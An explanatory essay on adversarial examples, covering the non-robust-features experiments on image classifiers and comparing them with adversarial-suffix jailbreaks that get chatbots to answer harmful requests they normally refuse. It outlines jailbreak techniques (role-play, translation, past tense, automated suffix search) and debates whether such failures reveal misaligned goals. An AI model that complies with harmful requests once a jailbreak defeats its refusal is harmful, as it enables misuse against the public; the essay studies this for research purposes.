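# Adversarial examples as non-robust features, and what optimized attacks reveal about a machine's goals

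## Two ways to read a failure that someone searched for

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually by a search, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The term dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make image classifiers (programs that label pictures as, say, "airplane" or "cat") fail consistently. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier that year. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, claims to have coined the term while helping with Szegedy's paper, and concedes that the field has never agreed on a definition. He prefers one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attempt fails. Similar attacks now work on chatbots, and people disagree about whether a successful one reveals something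 about the system's goals, a question hardly anyone argued about with image classifiers.

In the best-known image case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. They computed the pattern from the classifier they were attacking, a network called GoogLeNet. The network labeled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference between them. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the pictures with their labels.

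In the chatbot case, a user asks for help with something plainly harmful and the chatbot declines. The user then resends the request with a string of characters added to the end, often nonsense to a human reader, and the chatbot answers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* describes an automatic search for such strings, known as adversarial suffixes, and compares it with the older attacks on image classifiers.

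People disagree about what the chatbot's answer shows about the model's goals, whereas nobody concludes from the panda that GoogLeNet wanted to see a gibbon. On one reading, the developers trained the model to refuse, but the training never changed its underlying inclination, and the string exposed that inclination. The LessWrong post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* defends a version of this reading. It argues that the model did not learn the rule against helping people cause serious harm, only narrow stand-ins that happen to produce refusals on the kinds of request it met in training.

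On the other reading, the string exploited signals the model happens to rely on, as the faint pattern did with the panda. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced many image errors to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label, though a small change to the image can reverse that link. If something similar happens inside a chatbot, the failure doesn't settle what the model is inclined to do. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly objected that a system can be fooled without being misaligned, that is, without tending to act against what people intend.

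Both sides can accept that the model uses the wrong signals, because a "narrow stand-in" for a rule is itself a signal that the model relies on. They disagree about whether using the wrong signals amounts to having the wrong goal. The answer depends largely on what an attacker computes and on what safety training does to a model.

### How an attacker computes the change

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs a probability for each label. The weights start out random, so the output is worthless at first. Developers supply pictures with their correct labels, and a formula called the loss function (or cost function) measures how far the output is from the correct answer. Training changes the weights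 a little at a time to reduce the average loss.

The gradient gives the direction of each change. It is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly and everything else stayed the same. A training step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the network also labels most new pictures correctly, provided they resemble the training pictures.

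The training procedure doesn't specify which patterns the network should use. Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" broadly, to mean any function of the input that can serve as a signal for the output. "Has ears" is a feature, and so is a faint texture that no person would notice. The cost function depends only on whether the answer was right, so a texture that predicts the label as well as the ears do is just as useful in training.

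An attacker uses the same mathematics and swaps what varies. The weights now stay fixed and the picture changes. The gradient becomes a list of slopes for the pixel values, and each slope gives the effect on the cost of brightening that one value slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

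Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the cost function. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists the slope of $J$ with respect to each pixel value, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. The attacker adds the resulting perturbation, $\eta$, to the picture. This moves every pixel value up or down by the same tiny amount, $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises $J$. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

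Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small perturbation can have a large effect because many tiny changes add up. Consider a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ values and the weights have an average size of $m$, changing every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total shifts it by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, that comes to 10.5. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like sums, locally, for the same thing to happen. Chance would almost never produce the right combination of increases and decreases. It has to be derived from a model's weights, which is why these failures stay hidden until someone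 searches for them.

The recipe above causes a mistake but doesn't control which one. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label changes the input to lower the loss for that label instead. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains this with a picture of an airplane. The attacker finds out which direction of change makes "cat" more probable, then gives the picture "a little push" that way. Goodfellow points out that some attackers need this precision. An intruder at a door with face recognition has to be mistaken for a specific person who has access, because being mistaken for someone without access won't open the door.

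Researchers usually cap the size of the perturbation. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger $\epsilon$ fools the classifier more often but is easier for a person to spot. Goodfellow adds the more practical reason that if the change is small enough, researchers can assume the original label still holds and score the classifier's answer without asking a person to label the altered picture. In his view, the cap is a convenience for basic research, and real attackers don't need to respect it.

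The calculation also requires the model's weights, which many companies keep private. An attacker without them can train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on that, and try the result on the target. Researchers call it transfer when an attack works on a model it wasn't computed for, or when a string computed for some harmful requests also works on others.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

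A language model starts out as a text predictor. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses a sequence of tokens to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. To write, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, and developers use the gradient to adjust the weights, as they do for a classifier.

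This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it, and the loss function does not distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

Models learn to refuse in a second stage, post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a mixture of several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, which can include harmful requests followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and the training makes the kinds of replies they prefer more probable and the others less so. Developers may also collect inputs that have defeated earlier models and train the new one to refuse them. The part of post-training that aims at refusing harmful requests is called safety training.

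A refusal is therefore also predicted text. Safety training has made tokens such as "I can't help with that" more likely after certain requests, and the tokens that would begin an answer less likely. It did this by rewarding outputs on a finite set of examples, which doesn't determine how the model computes those outputs. A model could do very well in this training by learning a general rule against assisting with serious harm, or by learning cues, such as particular words in a particular tone, that happened to accompany the harmful requests in the training set. Models that learned the rule and models that learned the cues would be hard to tell apart on requests like those in the set.

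A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for example by telling the model to play a character without rules, translating the request into a less common language, or putting it in the past tense. An adversarial suffix is instead found by a search that holds the model's weights fixed and varies only the input, so it is the kind of jailbreak most similar to the panda's perturbation. Developers have made jailbreaks harder to find, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the success rate of attacks on safeguards is still relatively high, though falling. Many chat products also filter inputs and outputs. These filters can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but they provide no information about the model itself.

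### Three questions about one failure

In this dispute, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards competently across varied situations. "Motivation" can mean the same thing, and neither word implies feelings or consciousness. A navigation program directing a driver to an address finds another road if one closes, and plans a new route if the driver misses a turn. We can tell that reaching the address is its goal because its directions change while the destination stays the same. A car that rolls down a hill and stops at the same address has also arrived, but a single arrival is no reason to think the car has a goal.

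With that definition in hand, the chatbot's answer raises three questions which people often run together.

One successful attack is enough to show that someone can make the system do harm. This matters to the developer and the public whatever the explanation for the failure, because it allows misuse, in which a person uses the system to cause harm. In the chatbot case, that person wanted the harmful answer, found or borrowed the string, and typed it in.

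One question is which features of the input the system relies on to produce its output. To test a candidate feature, researchers alter or remove it, leave the rest of the input alone, and observe whether the output changes. A working attack is a useful lead because the perturbation must have acted through some feature. Researchers need further experiments to identify that feature and to establish whether it also contributes to the model's ordinary correct answers.

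The last question, what the system steers towards, is the only one about goals, and by the definition above we cannot answer it from a single output. We need evidence from many situations, especially ones where two outcomes that always coincided in training no longer do. There, a system may turn out to pursue, as skillfully as before, something that merely accompanied the intended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and it requires that the system still be skilled. A navigation program that efficiently took drivers to the wrong address every time would be a candidate, while one that crashed or gave random directions would just be broken.

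The answers can differ widely, as when a bank clerk pays out money on a forged signature. The forger has shown that the bank can lose money this way, and perhaps also that the clerk checks little besides the slant of the letters. The forgery doesn't show whether the clerk is honest, because an honest clerk might have paid too, not just a crooked one who was glad of the excuse. To find out, the bank would have to look at what the clerk does on other days, with other customers, when there is something to gain.

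The question about steering barely arises for the panda, because GoogLeNet receives a picture, produces a label and stops. It never has an obstacle to get around or a second route to take. A chatbot produces long stretches of text in which each part depends on what came before, and developers increasingly connect such models to tools and let them carry out tasks over many steps. Such a system is at least a candidate for having goals. This is one respect in which the comparison between the two failures may not hold. It is also why the possibility that the chatbot has a hidden inclination is worth examining, even though the same claim about GoogLeNet would be silly.

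How strongly a successful suffix supports that reading depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding such a suffix if the reading is true, divided by the probability of finding one if it is false. The evidence is strong when the ratio is far above one and negligible when it is close to one, however alarming the result may be.

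## Image classifiers trained only on adversarial perturbations

A successful attack doesn't show whether the feature it exploits helps classify ordinary pictures. The classifier might be reacting to a pattern that is meaningless outside its training pictures. Or the pattern might tend to accompany cats in general, in which case the attack exploits part of how the classifier normally recognizes cats. To separate these possibilities, Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on pictures in which little except the perturbation matched the label, then tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. Classifiers that had learned only accidental patterns should have done no better than guessing.

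### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are simplest with two classes, whose labels $y$ are $+1$ and $-1$. A feature is a function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the data, which makes features comparable. For a positive number $\rho$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if

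$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of pictures and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. A feature that consistently disagrees with the label is just as useful, because reversing its sign makes it agree.

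Now suppose an attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$, for instance all changes below a certain size. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The symbol $\inf$ stands for the worst case, in which the attacker picks, for each picture, the allowed change that most reduces the agreement between feature and label. A useful non-robust feature meets the usefulness condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition for every $\gamma$ of zero or more, so under attack it points, on average, to the wrong label.

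In the simplified model that goes with these definitions, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and outputs the sign of the total. Training lowers a loss such as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

Each feature contributes its weight times its usefulness, and $\delta$ appears nowhere. If a robust feature and a non-robust one are equally useful, they lower this loss equally, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. Adversarial training does, because it uses the loss on the worst allowed version of each picture:

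$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Developers attack each picture during training and train the network to give the original label anyway. Relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse then raises the loss, so the network learns to depend on that feature less.

### An illustration with two features

This example uses invented numbers in a small case of a set-up that Ilyas and colleagues analyse. Each "picture" consists of two independent measurements, a coarse one, $x_1$, and a fine one, $x_2$. Both follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), with averages of $(1,\ 0.1)$ for class $+1$ and $(-1,\ -0.1)$ for class $-1$, and variances of $1$ and $0.001$ in both classes. The fine measurement's average differs by only 0.2 between the classes, compared with 2 for the coarse one, but it varies much less within each class,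 with a standard deviation of about 0.03 compared with 1.

A classifier that uses only the coarse measurement is right 84% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, giving the score $x_1 + 100\,x_2$, and is right 99.95% of the time. For class $+1$, the score has an average of 11 and a standard deviation of about 3.3.

Suppose an attacker can shift a measurement by 0.2. Shifting the fine measurement against the class moves the score by 20, so the average for class $+1$ falls from 11 to −9 and accuracy drops to about 0.3%. The same shift on the coarse measurement moves the score by 0.2 and leaves accuracy above 99.9%. Under the definitions, after rescaling, the fine feature has a usefulness of 0.95, which the attacker can turn into −0.95. The coarse feature has a usefulness of 0.71 and keeps 0.57 in the worst case. The fine feature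 is non-robust but predicts the label better, so any training method that counts only correct answers will rely on it heavily.

For data like these, Ilyas and colleagues proved what adversarial training changes, at least for small perturbations and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem. The classifier still learns the true averages, but it behaves as if each variance $\sigma^2$ were larger than it is:

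$$\sigma_r^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^4}$$

The quantity $\lambda$ falls as the allowed perturbation grows. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.01, the coarse variance rises only from 1 to 1.02, while the fine variance rises almost fourteenfold, to 0.0137. The weight on the fine measurement drops from 100 to about 7. Accuracy on unaltered data falls to about 95.5%, and accuracy under the same 0.2 shift rises from 0.3% to about 60%.

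An example like this explains the logic, but only experiments can show whether photographs work the same way. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a result that doesn't carry over to real images. On a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after training on data that an arbitrarily strong adversary has perturbed.

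### Pictures rebuilt from a classifier's features

Ilyas and colleagues used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, birds and cats. Restricted ImageNet contains larger pictures, which they sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, fish and insects.

The researchers used an adversarially trained network as a filter, because nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones directly. The second-to-last layer of such a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer only takes weighted sums of them, so these numbers are the network's features under the definitions. For each training picture, the researchers chose another picture at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 small steps until the network produced nearly the same list for both. They gave the adjusted picture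 the training picture's label. Since they chose the starting picture without regard to that label, whatever remained of it should carry no information about the label, and only the features that the robust network used should still predict it.

The result was the "robustified" set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter and called the result the "non-robust" set. Its pictures mostly still look like their random starting pictures. They trained new networks on each set, without any attacks during training, and tested them on CIFAR-10 pictures, both unaltered and attacked.

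| How the network was trained | Unaltered test pictures | Attacked, size 0.25 | Attacked, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Attack size here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

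Ordinary training on the robustified set produced a network that classified almost half the pictures correctly under the weaker attack, compared with under 5% after ordinary training on the original pictures. Only the training pictures differed. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, uses this result to argue against any claim that one component of standard training, such as a particular network design, causes the weakness regardless of the data. The new network was still much less robust than the one that served as the filter, partly because the rebuilt pictures differ from normal ones. The researchers got the same results with network designs different from the filter's, so the rebuilt pictures weren't simply a coded copy of the filter's weights.

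A network trained on the non-robust set, whose pictures mostly look like the wrong object, labeled almost 88% of normal pictures correctly. But an ordinary network also uses some robust features, and these may have survived the filter, so isolating the non-robust features required a different kind of dataset.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

This time Ilyas and colleagues started by training an ordinary classifier on the normal training set. For every training picture $x$ they chose a target label $t$ and computed a small perturbation that made the classifier output $t$:

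$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ L_C(x',\,t)$$

The researchers used 100 gradient steps to search all pictures within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original for the one with the lowest loss for label $t$. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. After replacing the correct label with $t$, they trained a new classifier from scratch on the perturbed, relabeled pictures. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. For example, a picture that plainly shows a bird might have the label "cat", though the only catlike thing about it is a perturbation that nobody can see.

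The experiment used two versions of the training set. In the random set, each target was chosen at random from all the classes, so the visible object was almost no help in predicting the label. In the deterministic set, the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so every bird was labeled "cat", every deer was labeled "dog", and so on. The table gives the accuracy of the new classifiers on normal, correctly labeled test pictures.

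| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new classifiers learned a good deal about real photographs from both relabeled sets. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the nine groups are very unequal in size. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes, so if the test pictures follow those proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But a classifier wouldn't learn to do that from the relabeled sets, because random targets make every label about equally common, and deterministic targets give the many dog pictures another group's label.

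In the lecture *Are All Features Created Equal?*, Mądry, one of the researchers, describes a version of the experiment with only dogs and cats. In the training set, every dog is labeled "cat" and every cat is labeled "dog". A classifier trained on this set still labeled 78% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The classifier trained on the random set scored higher, but its score is weaker evidence because the perturbations might carry traces of robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by at most 0.1. That attack is too small to turn a cat into a dog on this feature. But if the labels are random and every perturbation pushes the feature towards the assigned label, the feature will average 0.1 in pictures labeled "cat" and −0.1 in those labeled "dog".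 A new classifier could learn the correct, robust rule from that slight difference, and its accuracy would then not be evidence about non-robust features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of this happens by training a linear classifier on the relabeled sets, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. When trained on the random set, the classifier labeled 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so there was some leakage, and a more complex classifier might have found more. When trained on the deterministic set, it labeled only 6.81% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

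The deterministic set avoids the problem because its robust features are strongly associated with the wrong class. A classifier that learned to recognise birds by their visible shape would call them cats in the test. In the two-feature illustration, the equivalent is to shift the fine measurement by 0.2 towards the other class and swap the label. The coarse measurement then usually indicates the old class, while the fine one usually indicates the new class. The best rule for this training set is $-x_1 + 100\,x_2$, which is right 99.7% of the time on unaltered data even though it gives the coarse measurement the wrong sign. A classifier that learned only from the coarse measurement would be right 16% of the time.

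Ilyas and colleagues also tested which features the new classifier relied on more. Both the visible object and the perturbation predicted the label in the deterministic CIFAR-10 set, so the classifier could have learned from either. They scored it against the correct labels and against the shifted labels, which are the answers a classifier would give if it had learned from the visible objects. It matched the correct labels on 43.7% of the test pictures and the shifted labels on 16.2%. They then rebuilt the set, using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. Small changes seldom alter that network's output, so these perturbations contained little non-robust signal. The classifier trained on this second set matched the correct labels on 5.8% of the pictures and the shifted labels on 65.5%. Relabeling alone therefore doesn't teach a classifier the correct labels, because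 the perturbations must also carry information about the target class.

The experiment also worked on a second test set, CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had collected separately. Classifiers trained on the random set scored 55% on it, and those trained on the deterministic set scored 44%. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each independently reproduced the relabeling experiment, though both had started out sceptical. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images.

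Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, explained the MIT experiment as a case of distillation, in which one model's knowledge passes to another through its outputs. He trained a classifier on unmodified pictures that all had wrong labels, and it still did well on the normal test set. The wrong labels were a model's own errors, which contain information about what the model has learned. Engstrom and colleagues largely accept this description. A moderately good classifier might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new classifier trained on that error learns to connect green with frogs, which helps on real frogs. The information passed on must be something the old classifier used, and if it were useless on real pictures, the new classifier would fail on them too. Wallace's account seems right about how the information travels, and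 it doesn't contradict the main finding.

Robust and non-robust features are probably less separate than their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) trained a classifier on images in which only non-robust features were useful, then tested it on images in which only robust features were useful. The classifier scored well above chance, which suggests that networks learn the two kinds in an entangled form. A perturbation that looks like noise may be linked to shapes that a person would recognise.

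### Why an attack on one classifier works on another

If the patterns belong to the photographs, they also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to learn similar non-robust features, even if their designs and starting weights differ. A perturbation that reverses such a feature for one network then reverses it for the other, so an attack computed on a substitute model has a fair chance of success. Transfer is harder to explain if each network has its own accidental sensitivities, because there is no obvious reason for them to match.

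Ilyas and colleagues tested this account with five network designs. They built a deterministic set using a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained each design on it. The designs that then scored higher on normal test pictures should be the ones that tend to pick up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50. Separately, they trained the five designs on normal data and measured how often perturbations computed for the ResNet-50 also fooled them. The designs that had scored higher after training on the deterministic set were fooled more often. The same relationship held when they counted only attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

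This result is a correlation across only five designs. Networks trained on the same task could also share mistakes unrelated to useful features, so transfer alone wouldn't show that the perturbations contain such features. The relabeling results strengthen the case, as does *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which found that perturbations built to fool one network and no others taught a new classifier almost nothing about the correct labels.

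On this account, two classifiers make the same mistake on a perturbed image of a bird because both learned a texture that correlates with cats in their training photographs, which does not require them to share a goal.

### Sensitivity and reliance

Engstrom and colleagues contrast two imaginary worlds. In "World 1", a classifier is sensitive to a feature that doesn't help on natural pictures, perhaps because it fitted a few training examples by chance, and an attacker can exploit this by changing the feature slightly. Adversarial examples would then be ordinary bugs, and training methods that reduce overfitting might remove them. In "World 2", the classifier relies on a feature that does predict the label, and the attacker reverses that feature. Preventing chance fits in training wouldn't help, since the classifier gets some of its correct answers from the same feature.

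Attacks succeed in both worlds, but a new classifier trained on the perturbations would perform differently in each. In World 1, it would learn to depend on a feature that is useless on natural pictures, so it would score around chance on the normal test set, or below chance if trained on the deterministic set. A score of 43.7% would be very surprising in World 1 and is easy to explain in World 2, so it is strong evidence for World 2, at least for perturbations computed by the standard method.

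Engstrom and colleagues limit their claim in two ways. They accept that adversarial examples can sometimes be bugs, and cite earlier theoretical work in which overfitting produces them. They also accept that the network matters as well as the data, because a useful non-robust feature causes trouble only if a network can learn it, and some designs might not.

The formal definition also has a gap. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. The attacker would then be reversing only the useless part, which would amount to World 1. This cannot explain the result from the deterministic set. If the perturbations had reversed only useless parts, the useful parts would still have indicated the original object, and the new classifier would have learned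 to match each object with its shifted label.

"Useful" also means useful on average, for a particular set of pictures and a particular task. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unperturbed test pictures on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only in supervised classification, where a network learns from labeled examples. It proposes calling a feature truly useful only if it also works under other ways of training, and by that standard it classes non-robust features as shortcuts. This is a reason to doubt that non-robust features capture anything deep about cats, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that classifiers trained on labels rely on them.

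In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Buckner suggests that some of these patterns might fall between signal and noise, as artefacts, meaning regular effects of the interaction between an instrument and the world. An artefact can help predict something and still mislead people who don't know where it comes from. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A listener who thinks the horn itself has changed is wrong, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. If Buckner is right, the classifier would still be relying on non-robust features, but those features may be products of how networks process pictures as well as of the pictures themselves.

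### Who decides that a change is small

The classifier's mistake on the perturbed bird looks absurd because a person can't see the added noise and still sees a bird. To remove that advantage, Mądry asks his audience to imagine sorting meaningless patterns labeled "tap" and "toc" instead of animals labeled "dog" and "cat". Like the classifier, a person sorting these patterns would know only which examples belonged to which label, and would use whatever predicted the label.

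People also set the size limit on a perturbation, and it treats every pixel value alike. By that limit, a shift of 0.2 in the two-feature illustration is equally small in both measurements. But the shift is a fifth of a standard deviation in the coarse measurement and more than six standard deviations in the fine one. A perturbed example of class $+1$ has a fine measurement that is typical of class $-1$ and very rare in its own class.

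The variances of the data define a measure of distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a change to the input and $\Sigma$ records the variances. By this measure, a change is large if it goes in a direction in which the data vary little. For their Gaussian model, Ilyas and colleagues proved that the extra loss an attacker can cause comes from the mismatch between this distance and ordinary Euclidean distance. For a given total variance, that loss is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, because the two measures then differ only in scale. They conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", since the people who set the limit on the attacker's changes chose the notion of similarity that the classifier violates.

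This gives a fairly definite answer about the classifier's goals. The perturbation shows which patterns the classifier uses. When it labels a perturbed bird "cat", it is relying on patterns that help it recognise real cats, which someone has added to the picture. A hidden preference for the answer "cat" would add nothing to this explanation, and would make it harder to understand how the classifier performs on normal pictures, where the same patterns lead to correct answers.

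The classifier still doesn't match what its developers had in mind. They probably wanted it to recognise a cat by roughly what makes it a cat to a person, but they trained it on a loss that counted only correct labels. It did well on that loss by using signals the developers hadn't thought to exclude. To exclude them, developers have to decide which changes to a picture shouldn't affect its label and build that decision into the training. Adversarial training does this for one kind of change, but it lowers accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures by about four percentage points.

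## Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature

The relabeling experiments show that perturbations from the standard method contain patterns that help classify real photographs. Other perturbations might fool a classifier just as reliably but contain nothing that helps it classify real photographs. Nakkiran built some of these, and researchers have since disagreed about how common they are and what causes them. An attacker can find a perturbation that works without learning which kind it is.

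### An attack that fools only one network

The standard method for making adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the picture in many small gradient steps towards the wrong label, and brings it back within a size limit whenever the total change gets too large. Nakkiran suspected that these steps add real features of the wrong class. For example, airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so PGD may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer to get it labeled "airplane", and bluer pictures really are more likely to show airplanes.

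To keep such features out, he trained ten more networks of the same design on the same pictures, each from different random starting weights. He then had the search minimize the sum of two losses:

$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i, x, y)]$$

The first loss is low when the network under attack, $f$, gives the wrong label $y_{targ}$. The second is low when the ten other networks, $f_i$, still give the correct label $y$. If a bluer background makes all eleven networks more likely to answer "airplane", it lowers the first loss but raises the second. The search therefore favours changes that affect only $f$.

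Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a new network that was not used in the search. He also repeated the deterministic relabeling experiment, in which each class is relabeled as another (every bird as "cat", for example). The table compares his method with PGD on CIFAR-10 under two kinds of size limit. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel value (here at 8/255). An L2 limit, the kind used in the original relabeling experiments, caps the overall size of the change (here at 2.5).

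| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a new network | Retrained classifier, correct labels | Retrained classifier, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but almost never worked on other networks. Classifiers trained on them did much worse than guessing on normal pictures, because they had learned to match the visible objects with the shifted labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and got 7.8% accuracy on normal pictures, compared with 33.4% when the classifiers were trained on ordinary perturbations.

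Besides keeping out features of the wrong class, the second loss may lead the search to add patterns typical of the original class, because the loss falls further as the ten networks become more certain of the correct label. A new classifier would connect those patterns with the shifted label, which would lower its score on normal pictures. So the 2.5% is not a clean measure of how little signal the perturbations carry about the wrong class. But if the search does add such patterns, it is even more striking that the attacked network still gives the wrong answer.

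### What the original researchers had claimed

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features, only that fixing every bug would still leave classifiers vulnerable. Nakkiran's broader reading was natural, though, because the abstract of the original paper by Ilyas and colleagues states that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features". Their revised version adds a footnote that cites Nakkiran's construction and allows for other causes.

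Engstrom and colleagues also used Nakkiran's result to support their own explanation. If attacks transfer because networks learn the same useful features, then perturbations without such features should not transfer, and a new classifier should learn nothing from them. Both predictions held for Nakkiran's perturbations. When Engstrom and colleagues added his dataset to their plot of transfer against learning, the new point fell close to the existing trend.

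Engstrom and colleagues also make a weaker argument in their reply, that a new classifier would have relied mostly on the visible objects if PGD had added only a trace of useful signal. In their own experiment, the classifier matched the correct labels far more often than the shifted ones. But in Nakkiran's L-infinity run with ordinary PGD, the classifier matched the shifted labels 40.4% of the time and the correct ones only 23.7%. Which signal a classifier relies on more apparently depends on the details of the attack. Even so, 23.7% is far more than a classifier could score by learning only the visible objects, so the perturbations did contain useful signal.

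Goh's estimate of how much robust features leaked into the random set needs a correction. He compares his lower bound of 23.5% with a total score of 88%, which appears to be the score for Restricted ImageNet. He ran his test on CIFAR-10, where the total was 63.3%, so robust features could account for more than a third of it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the deterministic set avoids the leakage problem.

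### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also invented a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Every picture is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that looks at average brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel.

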